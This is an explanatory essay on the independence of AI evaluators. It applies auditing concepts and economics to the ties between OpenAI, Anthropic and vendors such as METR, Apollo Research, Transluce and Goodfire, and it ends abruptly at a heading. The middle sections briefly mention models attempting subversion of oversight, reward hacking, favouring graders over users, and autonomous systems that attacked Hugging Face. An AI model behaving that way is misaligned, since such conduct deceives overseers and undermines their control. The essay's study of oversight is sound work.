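# Evaluator independence when one vendor serves AI developers, their auditors and their regulators

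## What does it mean for an evaluator to be independent?

AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models, test their own models and often pay evaluation vendors to test them as well. These vendors are firms or nonprofits that supply tests, testing tools or assessments of AI systems. Some also sell developers training data or research, and some work for governments. An evaluator is independent if it can judge a model without its own interests influencing the judgement. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies have faced questions about their independence for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from accountancy.

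In an invented case, a vendor sells a developer 5,000 training tasks in January that teach a model to refuse requests for help with computer break-ins. The developer likes them, and in May it buys a test suite from the same vendor: 400 new requests, with a rule that the model may go on sale if it helps with no more than eight. The model helps with four. In August the developer needs an outside report on its safeguards. The vendor now knows the model better than anyone else outside the developer, so it writes the report and concludes that the safeguards are adequate. A regulator with no access to the model reads the report.

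The regulator can't tell whether the model is safe, although it may well be, and nobody in this story has lied. If the vendor's staff overlooked a kind of attack when they wrote the training tasks, they probably overlooked it again in the test suite, and their report is unlikely to mention the gap. An unfavourable report would also have put next January's order at risk.

### Three jobs and three parties

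The vendor did three different jobs. Writing training tasks is part of development, which means building the system. The test suite is validation, which checks before or during use that the system works as claimed. The report is an audit, which examines afterwards whether people did the building and checking properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so it covers the company's conduct as well as the model. An auditor in August ought to ask whether 400 requests were enough and whether eight failures was a sensible limit, but here the vendor would be judging its own work from May.

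Some outside assessments do little to check a developer's safety claims. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives such assessments three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, probing its safety claims by other methods, and supplementing its staff when it lacks people or expertise. The Forum grants that the third is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer can therefore truthfully announce a third-party assessment when it has only brought in outsiders to supplement its staff.

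The term "third-party" is ambiguous. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary for testing and certification published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it by contrast with first-party and second-party assessment. First-party assessment is done by whoever provides what is being assessed. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, or a regulator acting to protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Control is what matters, so an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work.

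Writers on AI audits tend to classify evaluators by contract instead, and they disagree with one another. The table compares the ISO/IEC usage with that of *Outsider Oversight* (2022), *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), *AI auditing* (2024) and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

| Work | A firm that the developer hires | An outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | First-party if the developer controls it; third-party if it is independent | Third-party, or second-party if it acts for users |
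| *Outsider Oversight* | Third-party to some; others deny that it is "external", because of who pays | Useful oversight, but not conventionally an audit |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second-party | Third-party |
| *AI auditing* | Internal | External |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External | Third-party |

Almost any of these labels could apply to the vendor's August report. The ISO/IEC sense of "independent" is probably the most useful, as long as one asks separately who paid.

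### Why outsiders rely on evaluators

A regulator relies on an evaluator's report because it cannot examine the evidence itself. Much of that evidence is confidential, often for good reason (an exact account of how a safeguard fails would help people who want to break it), and interpreting it takes expertise. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Some models are never released outside the company that made them, and testing the public product reveals little about those models.

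The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that developers' internal evaluations were unlikely to be enough, because a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. It reached this view even though developers have the access they need and their evaluations were, in its judgment, more mature at the time than independent ones. Also, where nobody can check safety claims, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less to back them up.

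Hiring an evaluator shifts the problem of trust from the model to the evaluator, though. A reader who cannot inspect the model cannot fully inspect the evaluator's reasoning either, and must decide on other grounds whether to trust it.

### In fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code has some standing in more than 130 jurisdictions, requires both of anyone who audits financial statements. Independence in fact, which IESBA (2025) calls independence of mind, means that no influence compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's judgement was compromised.

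An evaluator can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. The vendor's staff might readily have failed the model, which would make them independent in fact, but no outsider could know that. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers may look independent while its lead tester privately hopes for a job at one of them.

Independence in appearance is the kind that rules can enforce, though it sounds shallower than independence of mind, because a regulator can forbid a contract but not a biased state of mind. The imagined third party weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knows or should know, so a hidden tie counts against the accountant even if the public never learns of it. The test's weakness is that accountants apply it to themselves.

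ISO/IEC define independence differently, as freedom from another organisation's control, and separate it from impartiality, which they define as objectivity about the outcome. Under these definitions, the vendor could be independent of the developer because it takes no orders from it, yet not be impartial because it wants the January contract. Statutes and the AI evaluators' own standards use other definitions.

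### Five threats

IESBA sorts the circumstances that can compromise an accountant's judgement into five kinds of threat. Finding a threat does not prove that anyone's judgement was compromised.

*Self-interest* is the most obvious threat to independence. Suppose the vendor earned $4 million from the training tasks and $200,000 from the report. A harsh report would put at risk business worth twenty times its fee. Auditors call it fee dependence when one client supplies so much of a firm's income that losing that client would hurt the firm.

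*Self-review* arises when an evaluator judges work that it did, designed or advised on, as the vendor does in August when it considers its own test suite. The definition covers earlier work by anyone in the same firm, so giving the report to a different team does not remove the threat. One of IESBA's examples is technology designed with the accountant's own knowledge, expertise or judgement, which describes a test suite well.

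*Advocacy* means promoting a client's position until objectivity suffers. If the vendor's director had told a legislature in June that this developer's models were safe enough to be exempt from a licensing rule, an adverse finding in August would have embarrassed both the director and the developer.

*Familiarity* grows over a long or close relationship. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside a developer with access to non-public systems and records, is exposed to it daily. After two years at neighbouring desks, an evaluator may accept "we looked into that, it's a bug in the test" as the answer to a question that a stranger would have pursued.

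*Intimidation* is pressure, real or perceived, that deters someone from acting objectively. For example, a developer might read a draft and remark that a rival vendor could evaluate its next model. *AI auditing* describes evaluators who work without a contract as vulnerable too, because companies may retaliate once they publish.

None of the five requires dishonesty. IESBA lists unconscious bias as an influence on judgement, including the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. A vendor that believes in its training tasks will focus on the 396 refusals, while somebody else might have started with the four failures and asked what they had in common.

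An accountant who finds a threat has to judge whether it is at an acceptable level, again as the informed third party would. If it is not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or decline the work, which IESBA accepts is sometimes the only solution. The vendor could have brought in outside reviewers for the August report or declined to write it.

### Four combinations

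In AI evaluation these threats arise largely from four arrangements. A remedy for one can leave the others untouched, so they need separate treatment.

The client may choose and pay the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluation typically happens because a developer opts in or commissions it. Because developers hold the information that testing requires, they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Fixing the price in advance rules out a contingent fee, one that depends on what the evaluator finds. But Brundage and colleagues argue that the evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable result.

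The evaluator may also sell the client other services. Auditors call these non-audit services, which include consulting, tax advice and software. The vendor's training tasks are the AI equivalent. Even if the regulator had picked the vendor for the August report and paid for it with public funds, the vendor would still have risked losing the January order.

The same tests or tools may be used both to build a model and to check it. Money matters less here, because even an unpaid vendor would carry its blind spots from the training tasks into the test suite. A model trained on one set of tasks may also do well on a similar set without being safe in general. A different firm that wrote the August report but relied on the May test suite would have the same problem, even if it had no financial conflict of interest.

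The vendor may work for both the company and its regulator. Suppose that in October the regulator, short of specialists, hires the vendor to help draft its guidance on testing. This comes close to IESBA's basic description of a conflict of interest, which is acting on the same matter for two parties whose interests in it conflict. The vendor could write guidance that its own test suite satisfies. It would also hold confidential information from each side that the other would want.

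### Independent and ignorant

An evaluator could avoid all four arrangements and still produce a useless report for lack of expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a minimum of independence for embedded evaluators: full editorial control, disclosed and managed conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties to the developer, and no payments that depend on the outcome. A person could meet all these conditions and know nothing about computer security. Accountants treat competence as a separate principle from objectivity.

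An evaluator also needs sufficient access. An honest and skilled tester who gets one week with the public version of a model may truthfully report finding no dangerous ability. That is weak evidence about what the model would do with its safeguards off, or in the hands of someone with three months to work on it. *AI auditing* observes that evaluators with no contract typically struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs. Evaluators invited by the developer may also lack sufficient access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers withholding details of their models and allowing very little time.

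*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that has freedom from undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep going. It treats none of these as a substitute for another. Its opening case is a joint exercise in 2025 that tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and some of its staff co-wrote the report on the exercise. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the documents record no instance of Kenya running a model. It is unknown whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the evaluation alone. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects, in which evaluators who controlled a test's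 design but not the computers, funding and model access behind it were never more than partly independent.

Refusing fees may not be enough to make an evaluator independent. Adan and colleagues count undue influence from the infrastructure provider as well as from the developer being assessed. They treat an evaluator running on a provider's free credits as only partly in control of its resources, because the provider can withdraw them. An unpaid evaluator may have as much to lose from a harsh report as a paid one, but it would lose access rather than money.

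People with the skill and access to evaluate AI models also tend to have ties to the developers. Few people can test the most capable models, and many of those who can hold shares in the companies that make them, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The vendor in the invented case is compromised in several ways, but it is also the outsider most likely to know where the May test suite has weak coverage. A regulator that disqualifies the vendor must find someone else who knows as much, then persuade the developer to give them access.

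## Which AI evaluators also work for the companies they test?

Most of the evaluations that AI developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. The researchers matched each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outside.

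A small group of evaluators does the outside evaluations, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. Some take money from developers they help to evaluate. The study also found that a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources supply much of the group's funding. The funding pattern was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had picked evaluators at random.

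It's unclear how worrying that last result is. A foundation with no stake in any developer could fund ten evaluators without giving any of them a reason to be lenient. But all ten would struggle if the foundation stopped funding them, and some might turn to developers for money.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so a private consulting contract would not appear. Developers write the system cards, so the 519 exclude any outside test that a developer left out of its card. Counting evaluations also gives a two-day probe the same weight as a three-month investigation. The 68% describes what developers publish and is only a rough guide to who does the testing.

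### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI named outside testers of its o3 model in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit. They included the American and British government AI institutes and three private organisations: METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI models; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; and Pattern Labs. They tested early versions of o3 as well as the candidates for release.

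OpenAI described how it compensated external testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offered all of them direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. Some declined, but OpenAI did not say who, so readers of a system card could not tell a paid evaluation from an unpaid one unless the tester disclosed it. OpenAI ruled out payments that depended on the results.

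OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which call the evaluator "Supplier". A supplier could use its work for non-commercial research, but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. It also had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI gave confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for reviewing drafts, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published reports after such reviews. But OpenAI could also refuse approval, and an evaluator bound by that contract could not freely explain the conditions it worked under.

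Some of the outsiders also advised on test methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of them for misuse to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the computing power to repeat this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods. They recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. The advice probably improved the experiment, but any assessor who then vouched for the final result was partly vouching for their own advice, which accountants would call self-review.

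### Inside OpenAI

By the autumn of 2026, the debate had shifted from how evaluators were paid to what access they had. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

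On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. The organisations differ a good deal in what they do and whom they do it for.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit, published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff spend six weeks on site examining OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, the tests meant to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading). They can see transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the raw text in which some models reason before they answer. Judging OpenAI's checks is closer to an audit than testing the models again would be.

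Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Transluce has editorial control over the public report, subject to redactions, but the report may not include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies themselves, so it sold them no products that year, although it makes a tool called Docent for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. The percentages count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would exclude a donation from someone who had just left.

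A developer cannot cancel an employee's donation as it could a fee. But the 32% comes from people at OpenAI's main rival, so a sceptic at OpenAI could suspect Transluce of being too harsh on OpenAI, just as sceptics elsewhere could suspect it of being too lenient on the rival. Transluce has committed to disclosing such funding, including money from a developer's competitors, alongside its findings. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

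**Apollo Research** has sent a larger team for longer. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under control. OpenAI's description of the work, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

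- that training did not reward subversion,
- that demanding tests do not bring it out,
- that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and
- that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo plans two public reports. It has also done three joint research projects with OpenAI, one of which tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. If OpenAI used those methods on the models Apollo is now assessing, Apollo is evaluating models trained with methods it helped test, though that is a weaker tie than having designed them. Another joint project found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader wanted over what users had asked for. That result was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the collaboration has not made Apollo reluctant to report unfavourable findings.

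Apollo also markets a monitoring product, Watcher. The fourth claim concerns whether OpenAI could detect subversion, and a company that sells monitoring could gain from a finding that existing monitoring falls short. This would bias Apollo towards more severe findings, a conflict of interest that people tend to overlook. It is not established whether OpenAI buys Watcher or pays Apollo for the pilot.

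**METR** plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, according to OpenAI's plan, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour, and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. The second assessment, agreed only in outline, would test those monitors. METR had recently done one such test with OpenAI.

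METR is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of the leading developers, a stricter policy than Transluce's. It does accept free access and tokens (the units developers use to measure use of their models) from developers, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied them. Without the tokens, METR would stay solvent, but much of its work would become slower or more expensive. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

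**Goodfire** differs from the other evaluators. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use its commercial platform on OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

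Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's work with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, although it is not established whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. An outsider who helps staff debug a training run is doing development. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it fits the third function in the Frontier Model Forum's list, in which outsiders supplement a developer's staff. But if Goodfire later judged whether the same training run had gone well, it would be reviewing its own work.

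### What the assessors may see and publish

OpenAI had set out its general principles in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions. The argument for the delay is decent when the finding is a working method of breaking a safeguard. It is weaker when the finding is about the company's conduct, such as a test that staff skipped, because publishing that would not help attackers.

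The November agreements give assessors more freedom than the 2025 contracts did. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce has a similar right. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused, and document its working conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.

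A separate rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It must confirm it independently, perhaps from logs if it has access to them, or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but presumably not the engineer's remark. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

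Assessors may have trouble even talking to a developer's employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

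OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to vet people before letting them work on site. But it is awkward for the company being assessed to judge its evaluators' conflicts of interest, and the same power would let OpenAI turn away an evaluator it expected to be difficult. Nobody has reported that OpenAI has used the power this way.

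OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is the minimum time required between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. Its protection depends on how long it lasts and whom it binds. For example, a rule that covered only individuals would stop a Transluce employee from taking a job at OpenAI straight after the pilot, but would not stop Goodfire as a firm from moving between repair work and assessment.

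Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo has been more critical. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo considers the pilot's scope too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and its head of research said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". It is encouraging that an evaluator can say this in public while its staff are still working at OpenAI. But OpenAI still decides what the assessors see, and both sides know that it can grant or withhold the next assessment. Transluce expects a fuller one in early 2027.

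### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what Altman promised. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessment results. The team has six members. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace.

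Anthropic's definition of independence includes holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially. METR meets the first condition and, as far as fees go, the second. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first big assessment under the new access, only free tokens, most of which were used for data analysis.

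In that assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised METR.

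METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

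METR had no fee at stake and unusually good access. Its conclusion was uncomfortable for Anthropic, and NPR reported that it had prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation. Publishing it counts in favour of METR's independence in fact. But readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and an outsider who suspected METR of softening or exaggerating the estimate would have little to check it against.

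The two organisations have also revised documents together. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of models automating AI research. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to change its public report to match. It is good for a review to lead to changes, but the next time METR examines that argument, some of the wording or substance may be METR's own. To its credit, METR published both versions of its review and an appendix on the differences.

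Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose test of virology knowledge OpenAI used on GPT-5, and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture is much closer to the conflict of interest that worries accountants. It and Anthropic had announced a business partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers, so a harsh assessment by Accenture would be bad publicity for something it sells.

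### When a developer owns the evaluator

Goodfire has ties to both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and it now works inside OpenAI. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026 for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

Anthropic's rule against equity would not cover this investment, because the rule concerns evaluators that own shares in developers, and here a developer invested in the evaluator. Such a stake usually raises the concern that the evaluator will be lenient towards its investor. OpenAI would instead worry that Goodfire might favour a competitor or pass secrets to it, but evidently thinks it can manage the risk. The takeover interest creates a different temptation, because a firm that hopes for an offer, or a better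 one, has a reason to please the likely buyer. Goodfire's owners turned the offer down, which suggests that they felt this temptation less than they might have.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software businesses use to test AI applications and probe them for security flaws. Once a developer owns such a tool, the tool's tests of that developer's models are first-party assessments in the ISO/IEC sense, however good the software is, and its tests of other companies' models are run on a competitor's software. Even if the people who built the tool are as honest as before, a customer using it to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's has to ask who chose the default tests. A developer can also get much of this influence without buying a whole vendor, as Meta did in 2025 with its stake in the training-data company Scale AI.

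The table lists the known ties as of early December 2026. "Undisclosed" means that OpenAI has offered to pay testers but has not named those who accepted.

| Vendor | Other work or products | Evaluation role | Payment | Ownership and donor ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Makes Docent; no revenue from developers in 2025 | Reviews OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Holds no equity in developers; 38% of 2025 revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI employees |
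| Apollo Research | Joint research with OpenAI; markets Watcher | Looks for subversion by OpenAI's models | 2025 testing: undisclosed; 2026 pilot: not established | Not established |
| METR | Technical help to government bodies | Assesses risk at Anthropic; examines a training run at OpenAI | No fee from Anthropic, but free tokens; OpenAI pilot not established | Donations, none from leading developers' employees |
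| Goodfire | Interpretability platform; helps debug training | Analyses OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not established | Anthropic invested in 2025; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| SecureBio | Virology test used on GPT-5 | Evaluator for Anthropic | OpenAI: undisclosed; Anthropic: not established | Not established |
| Accenture | Business partnership with Anthropic | Evaluator for Anthropic | Not established | Not established |
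| Promptfoo | Testing software for AI applications | Customers run its tests themselves | Not applicable | OpenAI announced its purchase in 2026 |

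## How does being chosen and paid by the client change what an evaluator reports?

An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to go easy on it, but it may lose other customers if it hides a bad result and somebody finds out. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much money is at stake on each side and how likely anyone is to find out. Economists have argued since the early 1980s about the same problem with auditors, who are supposed to protect investors but are chosen and paid by the companies they audit.

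### What an honest report costs

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, gave the standard account of this problem. As Simunic and Stein (1986) restate the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, the first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor's staff have to learn how the company works. Audit firms know this when they bid for a new client, so competition drives the first year's fee below that year's cost (accountants call this low-balling), and the winner expects to recover its loss from later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers the loss, so the client's freedom to leave can put pressure on the auditor.

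Having other clients gives an auditor a reason to resist pressure from any one of them. If it lets one client publish false accounts and the truth comes out, it may lose the future profit from all of them. DeAngelo treated that profit as collateral. A large firm has more to lose than a small one, so on this argument large firms should be more independent.

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Being paid by the client most directly affects whether the auditor reports a breach. It could also affect discovery, since an auditor who would rather not find a breach may not look very hard.

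The trade-off fits in one line. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's safeguards fail. If it says so, there is some chance, q, that the developer will take its business elsewhere, and the evaluator then loses R, the present value of the profit it expected from that developer. If it keeps quiet, it keeps the business, but there is a chance, p, that somebody exposes the false report, which would cost the evaluator L. Honesty is the more profitable choice if

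p × L > q × R

or, dividing by L, if p is greater than q × R / L.

In an invented example, the evaluator makes a profit of $0.6 million a year from the developer and expects this to last five years. At a discount rate of 10%, the five years of profit are worth about $2.3 million today, which is R. If an adverse report has an even chance of losing the client (q = 0.5), honesty costs the evaluator about $1.1 million on average. If exposure would cost it $40 million, honesty is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above about 3%.

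If the evaluator also sells the developer training data, at a profit of $2.4 million a year, and would lose both contracts together, R rises to $11.4 million. Honesty is then more profitable than lying only if the chance of exposure is above about 14%. For an evaluator that put the chance at 8%, signing the second contract would change the more profitable choice from honesty to lying. Fee dependence works this way: the more of its future profit an evaluator expects from one client, the more certain of exposure it has to be before honesty is more profitable.

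The condition does not include the fee for the current report, because R consists only of future business. A ban on contingent fees is still worth having, but it addresses a cruder problem, in which the fee for a report depends on its findings.

### What the condition leaves out

Simunic and Stein objected, among other things, that nobody had yet demonstrated that audits get much cheaper as the auditor learns, and that DeAngelo had neglected demand, meaning why some companies want a more credible audit than others do. The first objection matters less than it seems to, because the condition applies to any future profit, whatever its source. The second is more serious, because L is large only if the evaluator's other clients want honest reports, and some may want lenient ones. Those clients might well be interested in hiring an evaluator that they read had covered up for somebody else. L then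 has to come from someone other than the clients, such as a regulator that can withdraw a licence or investors who can sue.

L also depends on whether a good reputation is profitable. If newcomers can easily undercut a reputable evaluator, that evaluator earns little more than a disreputable one and has little to lose from damaging its reputation.

A developer can drop an evaluator within weeks of an adverse report, but a false report may take years to come to light, if it ever does. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can offset immediate rewards. They cite research in which people tended to gamble on a larger loss rather than accept a certain one. They also note that a firm and its employees have different interests. Even if a large audit firm could lose any client without much harm,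 the career of the partner in charge of that client's account might not recover.

Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so the threat of losing the client is real. They concede, however, that there is only indirect evidence that this threat lowers audit quality.

The condition's largest omission is honest error. It describes a choice between telling the truth and lying, which an evaluator who believes a mistaken report never makes.

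### Bias without intent

Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that deliberate corruption is the exception and that most biased auditors don't know they are biased. They suggested that auditors become compromised gradually, a process they called "moral seduction". In the first year, an auditor declines to challenge an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves something that plainly breaks the rules, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are both hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about cases like Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

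Professionals tend to reject this account of themselves. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, an accountants' representative testified: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." The commissioners wanted an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly traded an opinion for fees, and the industry's lobbyists replied that no such case existed. Moore and colleagues answered that if the bias is unconscious, no such memo would exist. Their reply is fair, but it makes the theory almost impossible to test on any single audit, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups of people who differ only in whom they work for.

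Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, made three such comparisons. The first used 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. Auditors told they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

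It's surprising that the instruction had any effect, because nobody stood to gain or lose anything and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put everyone on guard. All of the auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen. But there was no neutral group, so the true bias towards the company could be smaller than eight points if the investor's auditors were unusually strict. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

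The other two experiments measured private beliefs, which is harder to do with working professionals. In the second, 112 paid volunteers took part in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first gave their clients a public opinion on its value. Each adviser then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenters would see, so there was no reason to please the client. Advisers earned extra money if this estimate was close to $14 million, the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

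The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them, but they didn't know how much. Those who worked for buyers thought their estimates were about $130,000 too low, when they were $4.2 million below the professors' estimates.

The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some got a flat fee, some got a share of the client's gains, and some depended on the client for future business, which is the situation in DeAngelo's argument. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. With only 56 advisers split among three methods, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the advisers on a flat fee were also biased, even though they gained nothing from it.

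In the third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers and clients knew each other. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

These volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited on university campuses, were not auditors, so the result may not apply to people with training, professional standards and a licence to lose. Professionals did show a bias in the first experiment, but that was a weaker test because the cases were hypothetical and nobody's private beliefs were at issue. Their bias was also smaller and might not have been sincere, so the clearest evidence of sincere bias comes from amateurs. Neither experiment shows how large the bias would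 be in a real audit, with colleagues checking the work.

If taking a side is enough to shift what people believe, an AI evaluator that charges a flat fee and has no financial reward for leniency can still produce lenient reports, as long as its staff think of the developer as the client.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

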